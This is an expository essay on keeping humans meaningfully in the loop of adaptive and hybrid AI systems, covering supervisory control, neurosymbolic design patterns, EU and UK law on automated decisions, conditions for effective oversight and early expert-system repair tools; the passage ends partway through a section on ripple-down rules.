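# Keeping humans in the loop of adaptive AI systems: what the concept requires and where it breaks down

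## Loops, hybrid systems and adaptation

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an otherwise automated process. In the strict sense, the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. Everyday usage also covers anyone who watches a system, can stop it, or supplies the examples it learns from. Engineers used a version of the phrase about pilots in the 1960s, and it now appears in weapons policy, AI ethics guidelines and machine learning.

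Many AI systems combine written rules and definitions with components learned from data. Many also keep changing after deployment. To control such a system, people must be able to inspect it (see how it reaches its outputs), correct it (fix a particular fault) and steer it (direct its future behaviour). Researchers disagree about whether people can do this and what it takes. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, because "human in the loop" covers several different jobs.

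### From cockpits to training data

The loop was originally a control loop, like the one in a thermostat. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setting, the boiler switches on or off, and the sensor measures the new temperature. In early aircraft the pilot was the controller. Smith (1967) noted that those aircraft were unstable without a pilot, in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA series whose tenth volume is titled "Man in the Loop". Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot became more of a "systems manager".

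Smith described the pilot with the same kind of equations as the hardware, including a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds taken from experiments with real operators. Adjusting to a system's behaviour took much longer, perhaps 15 to 30 seconds, which Smith warned could be catastrophic in an emergency. A pilot with the authority to interrupt an automatic function also has to follow it closely enough to take over, so the design may as well give the pilot part of the work.

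The engineer Thomas Sheridan made the manager's role a field of study under the name "supervisory control". Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, then gave a general definition in which a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and motors, while a person, like a manager with staff, sets the starting conditions, adjusts the computer now and then, and gets information back. In the simplest case, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

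Sheridan and Hennessy split the supervisor's work into five steps, all done by one person: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to improve the next plan. They also accepted that this person could never be aware of everything going on in the system, so the designers had to choose what to display and when to raise an alarm.

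In aviation, people argued for years over whether pilots and air traffic controllers should stay in the loop. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, thought this was the wrong way to put it, since there are many arrangements between full manual control and full automation. The article describes a nine-step scale. At step 4 the computer recommends one way to do the task. At step 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At step 9 it acts and ignores the person. If the person does nothing, the computer carries out its recommendation at step 6 but not at step 5.

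Sheridan's example of what can go wrong is Asiana flight 214, which hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. The automatic throttle had switched to a mode that did not control airspeed. The three people watching the instruments could have intervened at any time, but none of them noticed the change, so they did not know they needed to.

Weapons policy adopted this vocabulary and simplified it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three types. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a person's command, one with a human on the loop acts under the supervision of a person who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop needs no human involvement. The organisation still counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged their supervision too limited to matter. Its *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched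 the on-the-loop type to what a US directive calls a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

By this point, "loop" mostly meant a person's relation to a decision instead of a circuit. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI also use it this way. As quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, they define human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". This is weaker than the strict sense, because a person who could intervene every time but never does would still qualify.

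Machine learning researchers usually use the phrase differently, to mean that people help train a system by interacting with it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example of marking an email as spam, which makes you one of many humans in the loop of the algorithm that filters everybody's mail. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), the phrase is broad but often refers to this sort of interactive training. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) divides such training by who controls it. In active learning, the system stays in control and picks the examples for a person to label. In machine teaching, a domain expert has control. Interactive machine learning lies somewhere between the two.

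In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) nearly reverse the strict sense of "human in the loop". They reserve the term for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people only supply input, such as a video recommender that takes viewers' corrections into account. They call the opposite arrangement "AI in the loop". For example, when a doctor prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee, the software flags the diabetes and the doctor decides whether the pain matters more. They argue that the two kinds of system should be tested differently, because accuracy is a useful measure of the recommender, but the doctor's system should be judged by whether patients do better.

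The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three jobs: deciding, supervising and teaching. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, find many more roles that the law might expect a person to play, but most of the confusion comes from mixing up these three. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, insist on separating teaching from the rest. They argue that training on human feedback is a loop but isn't designed to provide oversight, and that the decision systems in use today run on models whose training is already over. This seems right as a warning, but the distinction blurs when an organisation retrains a model on its own staff's decisions, because each decision then also teaches the model.

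### Written knowledge and fitted behaviour

Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that stores information in explicit, readable form in a knowledge base. The knowledge base can hold facts ("this claimant earned 900 in March"), rules ("if a claim is complete, process it") and a concept hierarchy, which records that wages and self-employed earnings are both kinds of income, so that any rule about income applies to both. A separate inference procedure combines these entries to derive conclusions that nobody entered. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes a similar use of rules, in which the person supervising a remote robot typically gives it goals and limits as if-then statements.

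Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, emphasize the separation between a system's knowledge and the procedure that uses it. This separation lets a person add, remove or correct an entry without changing the inference procedure. The system can also, in principle, justify a conclusion by listing the entries and steps that led to it.

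Someone has to put the knowledge into the system and organise it, and some kinds of inference take too much computation to be practical. Everyday knowledge is also full of exceptions, and Delgrande and colleagues say that researchers arguably still do not know how to fully represent and reason with sentences such as "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly".

Missing information also causes problems. Many databases use the closed world assumption, treating a statement as false if they cannot show that it is true. If a claimant's payslip is lost, a system that uses this assumption concludes that the claimant earned nothing. A more careful design records the earnings as "unknown". Another option is a non-monotonic logic, which lets the system draw a provisional conclusion and withdraw it when the payslip arrives.

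Machine learning systems get their behaviour from data. In the common supervised form, people label examples and a training algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Manning's *Introduction to Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car, which can recognise a pedestrian because people spent thousands of hours labelling pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings. A neural network is a model with many layers of weights. It can handle crumpled letters and odd phrasing that no one could write rules for, but it has no written rules that a person can read or edit. Changing one behaviour usually means training on more examples, which may alter other behaviours too.

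A hybrid system combines a learned part with rules, and researchers call it "neurosymbolic" when the learned part is a neural network. In the most direct design, the network supplies facts and the system applies the rules to them to reach conclusions. The rules stay in place while the system runs, so a person can still look at them.

Another design uses the rules during training. A person writes advice as Horn clauses, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the training algorithm treats them as constraints on what the model may learn. Natarajan and colleagues trace this idea to John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959 and list versions of it for neural networks and several other kinds of model. Because the advice shapes the model's weights, a person who later inspects the finished model may find no readable rules unless the designers also keep the rules running alongside it.

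Language models have made a third approach practical, in which the model can consult a knowledge base or write parts of one. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue thirteen ways to couple a language model with executable rules. They drew most of these patterns from applications of their own rule engine, FrameX.

| Pattern | What the language model does | What the rules do |
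|---|---|---|
| **What crosses the boundary** | | |
| Model as Sensor | Extracts candidate facts from text | Accept or reject each one |
| Model as Author | Drafts rules, tables or tests | Check the draft, which a person then adopts |
| Model as Translator | Converts questions into queries and proofs into prose | Supply the answer and its proof |
| Model Selects, Rules Write | Picks passages by identifier and words the text around them | Insert passages and values verbatim |
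| **Who controls whom** | | |
| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | Suggests an answer or action | Allow it, narrow it or refuse it with a reason |
| Rules Steer the Model | Responds to each request | Determine what to request and when |
| Critique and Repair | Retries after a refusal | Identify the fault and cap the retries |
| Division by Competence | Takes what the rules leave open | Settle everything they can |
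| Fail-Safe Union | Adds a verdict that can only make the outcome stricter | Apply the strictest verdict and treat silence as a reason for caution |
| **The model in the reasoning** | | |
| Model as Hypothesis Generator | Suggests possible causes | Test each and identify the deciding evidence |
| Model as Critic of the Rules | Reviews rules and conclusions | Log the criticism for a reviewer |
| Rules Teach the Model | Learns from labels, examples and grades | Produce these, with proofs |
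| **Over time** | | |
| Rule-Governed Memory | Suggests what to keep | Admit, replace, withdraw and select entries |

All thirteen use the same basic exchange. A rule issues a request, the model's answer comes back as a dated record, and another rule determines whether anything in that record becomes a fact. Acceptance depends on evidence that rules can check, such as whether a quotation occurs in the source document, and not on the model's confidence. This check catches invented quotations, but an answer can still quote the source accurately and misinterpret it.

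In Handschuh and colleagues' summary, a person makes the final decision in only two of the patterns, Model as Author and Model as Critic of the Rules. They also report cases where a language model alone did as well as or better than the hybrid, so adding rules does not guarantee better answers.

### How a system changes in use

Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 UK government white paper both include adaptiveness in their definitions of AI. The word had a narrower meaning for pilots. Sheridan's 2014 article distinguishes adaptive automation, which changes its own behaviour in response to conditions such as speed or traffic, from adaptable automation, which changes only when a person resets it. Almost all automation in aviation at that time was adaptable. AI systems can adapt in roughly four ways, which give people quite different opportunities to intervene.

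With periodic retraining, developers collect new data, fit a new version of the model and replace the old one. The model's behaviour stays constant between releases, so developers can test each new version before releasing it and reject it if it is worse.

Continuous learning removes that moment. The system updates its weights after each new example or small batch, as a spam filter might after every click. The version a person tested on Monday is therefore slightly different from the one running on Friday.

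Rule changes alter the knowledge base directly. A person can read a change before it takes effect, although a new rule can interact with old ones in ways that are easy to miss. In the Model as Author pattern, a language model drafts the change, and the software runs it against stored cases and lists the ones that newly fail. A person then decides whether to adopt the change.

A system with stored memory keeps notes from earlier work and adds some of them to later requests, so the same question can get a different answer next week without any change to the system's weights or rules. Rule-Governed Memory sets explicit rules for this process and records which notes went into each request, so a reviewer can at least trace what was added.

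The world also changes, whether or not the system does. This change, called drift, can affect the data, what a concept covers, or how the concepts in a hierarchy relate to one another.

### A benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office pays a supplement to people whose income has dropped. A neural network reads the payslips, bank statements and letters in each claim and produces values for a set of named concepts. A real office would need dozens, but two are enough to see how it works: "income has fallen" and "documents conflict". Two rules do the rest:

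- If income has fallen and the documents do not conflict, pay.
- Otherwise, investigate.

A caseworker looks at the result and makes the final decision. At the end of every month, the office retrains the network on those decisions. The office is invented, but its design is close to the Model as Sensor pattern, with a neural network as the sensor and monthly retraining added.

This example includes all three jobs. If no claim moves without the caseworker's signature, the caseworker is deciding. If the office instead sent payments out unless someone stopped them, the same caseworker would be supervising. In both cases the caseworker is also teaching, perhaps without knowing it, because of what happens at the end of the month.

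Suppose a delivery rider's latest earnings statement covers only two weeks. The network compares it with earlier statements covering full months and classifies the difference as a fall in income. It detects no conflict in the documents, so the result is "pay".

To inspect the decision, the caseworker opens the claim and sees both concept values and the rule that applied. The caseworker can then identify the mistake, which is that "income has fallen" should be false, but can't see why the network got it wrong because that part of the process is in the weights.

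The caseworker can correct it either by overriding the result, replacing "pay" with "investigate", or by changing "income has fallen" to false, so that the rules produce "investigate". Both methods send the rider's claim for investigation, but only the second leaves a record of what was wrong.

Steering changes how the system handles the next rider's claim. The office could add a rule that only complete months count in the comparison, but the network would then also have to output the period each statement covers. Or the office could label a few hundred part-month statements and train the network on them. Either step affects claims that nobody has seen yet, so it probably needs someone with more authority than the caseworker who spotted the problem.

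Monthly retraining makes this harder, because the network learns only from the final decision. If the network gives probability *p* to "income has fallen" and *q* to "documents conflict", and the system treats the two as independent, its probability for "pay" is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1 for the rider, "pay" is 81% likely. When the caseworker chooses "investigate", retraining pushes that probability down. It can do so by lowering *p*, as the caseworker intended, or by raising *q*, even though the rider's documents didn't conflict.

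The usual training penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) pushes equally hard on *p* and *q* at these values. After retraining, the network could be a little more likely to find conflicts in other riders' consistent paperwork. If the office had kept the caseworker's change to "income has fallen" and also trained on it, the network would at least have had a direct signal about which concept was wrong.

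## First view: oversight is real when the overseer has power, knowledge and independence

Many researchers and lawyers think human oversight can work if it meets certain conditions. An overseer is the person responsible for checking a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Oversight is meaningful when this person can and would change a wrong outcome, and nominal when the role exists but makes no such difference. On this view, the benefits office has to show what the caseworker is able to know and do, because the caseworker's signature alone doesn't show that the oversight is meaningful.

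The most detailed versions of the view come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Kevin Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist, co-wrote four of the papers discussed below, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. All four are conceptual papers that argue for conditions and definitions but do not test any overseers, real or simulated.

### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the main roles by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, in the strict sense, if the process produces no decision without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

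If the person does nothing, claims pile up behind a gate but go past a switch. Approval and veto, steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan's automation scale, differ in the same way. On the scale, moving from approval to veto is one more increment of automation, but Baum and Laux think it changes the kind of role the person has.

One person can hold several roles in the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. The driver is a gate for lane changes, because the car asks for confirmation of each one, and a switch for the route, because the car picks its own unless the driver objects. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

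Baum and Laux also distinguish three timings for the switch:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, as when a caseworker can stop a payment before it leaves the office.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews decisions afterwards, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes how the system handles later cases.
- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

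Review is synchronous if the reviewer can still change the outcome, however many hours have passed. If the office holds all its payments until a review on Friday, that review is synchronous. Only synchronous intervention can change the decision on the delivery rider's claim, but asynchronous review can still matter a great deal in an adaptive system because it can lead the office to retrain the network. Baum and Laux require that someone can revisit anticipatory limits during the system's life; otherwise, the limits count as ordinary design.

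They argue that a mandatory sign-off may provide no oversight at all. They define oversight as monitoring a process from outside and intervening when necessary, but a person whose signature the process requires is part of it. If that person signs everything without looking, a human has contributed to every decision without checking any of them. An overseer must be "systematically prepared" for the job and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially, and requiring a sign-off doesn't show that any of these conditions is met.

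Some of this is true by definition. A caseworker who reads each claim carefully before signing catches mistakes, and Baum and Laux would say that this caseworker holds both roles. They accept that this is sometimes unavoidable but worry that people who run a process lose the distance they need to criticise it. The distinction is still useful because an office that adds a signature must also make sure that the person signing has the time and training to refuse.

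They suggest that when one person has to do both jobs, the office can add an independent overseer at another level, or the software can show where the caseworker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the levels might work. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report about one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for drift across many patients and eventually retrains the system. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The benefits office could divide the work similarly, so that it would not rely solely on a tired caseworker to catch errors.

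Baum and Laux also ask whether the overseer could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who sees a risk score can still reason from the case file. But an intensive-care clinician who has long used an early-warning system may have learned to judge danger by the same signs the system uses. This clinician can still override an alarm, but is less likely to notice a kind of danger that the system misses. This independence comes in degrees, and Baum and Laux leave open how to measure it.

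### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first condition is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or if the workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option, such as a button that halts an entire production line, is still a real one.

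Epistemic access means that the overseer understands what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is enough to reduce the risk.

The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can remove it. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight is ineffective, however dedicated the person was at the start of the shift.

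Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions: they must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. That person may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but still lacks fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as having power, knowledge and self-control, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an office that gives a caseworker no usable information cannot fairly hold the caseworker responsible for missing an error.

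Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because different systems need different kinds of control. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for an admissions tool it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues also say that effectiveness comes in degrees, but they do not try to say how much is enough in a given setting.

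Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The person's easiest task is to take over when the system fails. A harder task is to detect the system's errors and override them. The hardest is to work with the system so that the two do better together than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave correct outputs unchanged.

The two approaches can seem to conflict when a well-trained caseworker with plenty of time still misses most of the network's mistakes because they are hard to see. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this caseworker lacks epistemic access. That reply is consistent, but it means nobody can confirm epistemic access without checking how many errors the caseworker catches.

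A related idea, "meaningful human control", has long been part of the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for it, tracking and tracing. Tom Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, summarises them in Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires its behaviour to lead back to people who can understand their role and bear responsibility for the consequences.

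The system's response to the delivery rider's claim fails the tracking test. The office pays the supplement to people because their income has dropped, but the network responded to a statement that covered fewer weeks. The fault is in the whole system, and would exist even if an excellent caseworker caught the error every time.

Tracing gets harder when the system changes. A manager may have understood the network well enough to approve it in January, but by March the office has retrained it twice. Unless someone examines each new version, perhaps nobody understood the version that handled the rider's claim.

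### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). The right has exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

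An obvious way around the word "solely" is to put a person at the end of the process. Two court rulings in 2023 made this harder.

Uber closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown this human involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

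The second case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a score, which is Baum and Laux's example, can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This is so even though SCHUFA could say that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. By the same reasoning, the benefits office's "pay" recommendation might count as the decision if caseworkers almost always follow it.

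Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, requires only that a person be present, so someone who approves a decision without reviewing it could satisfy it. This is a fair reading of the text, but the Uber ruling suggests that judges will look at what the person did.

They prefer Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which says that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. High-risk uses include some in public administration, hiring and credit scoring. The overseer must be able to:

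- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it runs
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The developer has to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present.

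That makes the duty look like a switch, as Baum and Laux say, but Article 14 also contains a gate. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The EU's lawmakers evidently thought mandatory sign-off could protect people in at least this case.

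Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. The override and the stop button provide causal power, and the requirements about understanding provide epistemic access. The article has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law mostly regulates what people do. They also note that the article mentions the system's output but never its input. This is a serious gap in the rider's case, because the mistake is easy to see on the two-week statement but can't be seen from the output, the word "pay".

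These duties were due to apply in August 2026. McClune (2026) reports in *AI's human in the loop means you* that amendments to the Act that year gave most companies until December 2027, and complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply. European standards bodies are meant to fill in the details, but Sterz and colleagues point out that following a standard only creates a presumption of compliance. Courts will still have to decide what "effectively" means.

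UK law, by contrast, has generally allowed significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, provided that safeguards are in place, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject* now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. People affected by such a decision must be able to get information about it, make their case, contest it and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

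The statute doesn't define "meaningful", although it lets ministers do so through regulations. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026 by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system, take the relevant data into account and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer has to check every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks or human involvement in designing the system are not enough.

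So asynchronous and anticipatory oversight don't count as human involvement under the UK draft. If the benefits office paid claims by default and audited a sample every week, the decisions nobody checked would count as solely automated. The same arrangement might satisfy Article 14 if the audits worked well. Because the two laws set different tests, an office could also pass the UK test and fail Article 14.

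Hybrid systems complicate this further. When a system automatically applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts, the ICO does not treat the result as the system's decision. The office's two written rules might count as simple rules on their own, but they depend on a network that evaluates each person's finances. That looks much more like the ICO's example of a solely automated decision, in which a system uses profiling to determine someone's benefits.

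In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed this point in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). As Crick quotes it, the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need enough time, and permission to act on that view. The government's deadline to respond has passed without commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In mid-November the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

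### The conditions in the benefits office

Suppose the delivery rider's claim reaches the caseworker with the mistaken result "pay".

The caseworker has causal power if changing "income has fallen" to false stops the payment and sends the claim for investigation. But if the software accepts the change and an overnight update restores the network's values before the payment run, the caseworker sees a confirmation message and the rider is still paid. The caseworker then has only a pseudo-option, and may not find out for months.

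To give the caseworker epistemic access, the screen could show both concept values, the rule that applied and the original statement with its dates. The caseworker would also have learned in training that the network can misread part-month statements. If the screen shows only "pay, 81%", the caseworker lacks epistemic access. An experienced caseworker might still suspect an error, but would have no way to check.

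Self-control depends largely on how the office organises the day. A caseworker with varied work and a manageable number of claims can stop and read the rider's statement properly, but one who has already seen 199 claims that looked fine that afternoon may look at the dates on the next without taking them in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats oversight as a job that someone has to design, considering whether the work is motivating and lets people build mastery.

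An overseer's intentions can fail even when the other conditions are met. Suppose the caseworker notices the two-week period and knows what to do about it, but the manager counts cleared claims and every override requires a written report, so the caseworker signs. Sterz and colleagues warn that although accountability can make people more careful, having to justify each override can also discourage overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding should not harm a person's career where managers measure throughput.

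Independence matters to all of these conditions. A caseworker who sees "pay" before opening the documents can anchor on that result and pay more attention to whatever supports it. To counter this, Sterz and colleagues mention the possibility of showing the result only after the caseworker has formed a view. That would remove much of the time saving that led the office to buy the system.

All these failures leave the same record, a signed claim and a wrong payment, but each needs a different fix. More training won't help a caseworker whose corrections disappear overnight, and a better screen won't help one who is afraid of the manager.

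### Testing whether the conditions hold

Critics such as Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubt that people can do what oversight policies expect of them. A narrower objection from within this first view is that even if people can meet those expectations, an inspector will struggle to tell whether they are doing so.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist can ask whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training on automation bias. This takes little effort, but a caseworker who ignored the training would still pass. The other way is to watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it requires people who know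 how to run such studies, and the results may not apply in another office.

Some requirements are also hard to test. An auditor can check whether a statement covers two weeks, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". An organisation could always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

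Several authors propose measures that an office could collect from its own records. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons and how long they take. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for auditors, including how the organisation logs overrides and whether it uses disagreements to update the system. The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, advises reviewers to record their reasoning when they accept a recommendation as well as when they reject it. This seems sensible, since a bare acceptance doesn't show whether the reviewer assessed the recommendation.

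Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. A rate of zero is suspicious unless the system is nearly always right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also cautions that a high rate isn't necessarily good. To see why, suppose the network gets 50 out of 1,000 claims wrong, and two caseworkers each review all 1,000.

| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
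|---|---|---|
| Wrong results overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Correct results overridden | 10 | 40 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 80 |

Both caseworkers have the same override rate. The first cuts the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 20, while the second raises it to 80, so the office would do better with no review than with the second caseworker's. To tell the two apart, the office has to know which of the original decisions were wrong.

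Time per case is better for detecting bad oversight than for confirming good oversight. A caseworker who signs a twelve-page claim after eight seconds has not read it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have studied it or may have been away from their desk.

The office can come closer to what it wants to know by planting errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system's answer is known to be wrong. The office could also use such cases as a test by slipping them into the caseworker's ordinary workload. It would need to include some cases where the system's answer is known to be correct, to find out how often the caseworker overrides those.

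Planted claims take up working time, so the office can use only a limited number, which makes the estimated detection rate imprecise. If a caseworker catches 16 out of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Planting more claims would narrow the interval, but it would also give caseworkers more chances to learn to recognise them. A caseworker who did so would score higher without being any better at finding real mistakes. The office must also keep planted claims out of the monthly retraining, or the network will learn from cases that never happened.

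Retraining also limits how long a result stays valid. Langer and colleagues leave open how often organisations should repeat such tests, including whether to repeat them after every system update. The benefits office updates its network every month, so a test in March measures how well the caseworker catches the mistakes of a network that the office will replace in April.

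## Second view: people can guide a system that shares their concepts

Power, knowledge and independence are conditions on the overseer and the workplace, but many researchers who build hybrid systems start with the software. They think people can stay in the loop only if the system reasons in terms those people can read and change. A caseworker who sees only "pay, 81%" can accept or reject it, but one who also sees the system's reason, "income has fallen", can say which part is wrong. The office can then use that answer to improve later decisions.

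The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They usually had no learned component, so the rule shown on the screen was the one that had produced the answer. This link is less direct in modern hybrid systems, so supporters of the view have to explain how people can still keep control.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a rule

MYCIN was an expert system that identified the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. Doctors supplied the medical knowledge, but most couldn't program, so a programmer had to turn what they said into rules. Randall Davis wrote another program, TEIRESIAS, to let doctors do this themselves. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reproduced a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN had named two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replied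 that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two others were missing. The repair took six steps:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the wrong answer. It gave weak support to *Pseudomonas* when an organism had certain laboratory features and its category was unknown.
2. The expert accepted the rule but said that the category should have been known. The organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.
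3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established this category, and marked the condition that had blocked each one. The expert thought both rules were correct and that neither should have applied, so a rule had to be missing.
4. The expert typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS misread its two conditions as four, and the expert corrected the software's version.
5. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with similar ones. Most of them also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so it offered to add that condition, and the expert agreed.
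6. TEIRESIAS ran the consultation again. *Pseudomonas* disappeared and the two missing bacteria appeared, because another rule could now make use of the category.

This was a demonstration, not a test. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, and he appears in the log as "Dr. Davis", the author of the repair. A real person did change the system during the session, but he had designed the software and knew what was missing. The session doesn't show whether a doctor who had never seen TEIRESIAS could have done the same.

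It does show why a specific mistake is a good place to start. Davis notes that "What should I know about the patient?" is very hard for an expert to answer. TEIRESIAS instead presented one error, the facts of the case and the reasoning behind the error, and asked what the expert knew that was missing from the program. By the third step, the expert only had to supply a rule that would identify one category of bacteria in one patient.

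Davis said this required the inference procedure to be sound already, so that only the knowledge base needed repair. Experts also had to be able to understand the program's behaviour in its own terms and to "think" in those terms when they added knowledge. TEIRESIAS let an expert report a wrong result without finding a wrong step in the reasoning, but Davis meant this as a last resort.

### Corrections stored as exceptions

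A rule that corrects one patient's diagnosis can make another's wrong, and in Davis's session TEIRESIAS reran only the case at hand. People who maintained expert systems soon ran into this problem. In Sydney, the program GARVAN-ES1 added clinical comments to laboratory reports, and its maintainers found the rules harder to change as the set grew. Their frustration led to ripple-down rules, a method that Compton and Jansen first described in 1988.

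Compton and Jansen thought earlier projects had misunderstood expertise. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), they held that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion, but justify it in a way that fits the case at hand. On this view, experts who can't state a general rule aren't being difficult, because expertise doesn't take that form. With Ripple Down Rules, experts only have to say what makes this case different from an earlier one.

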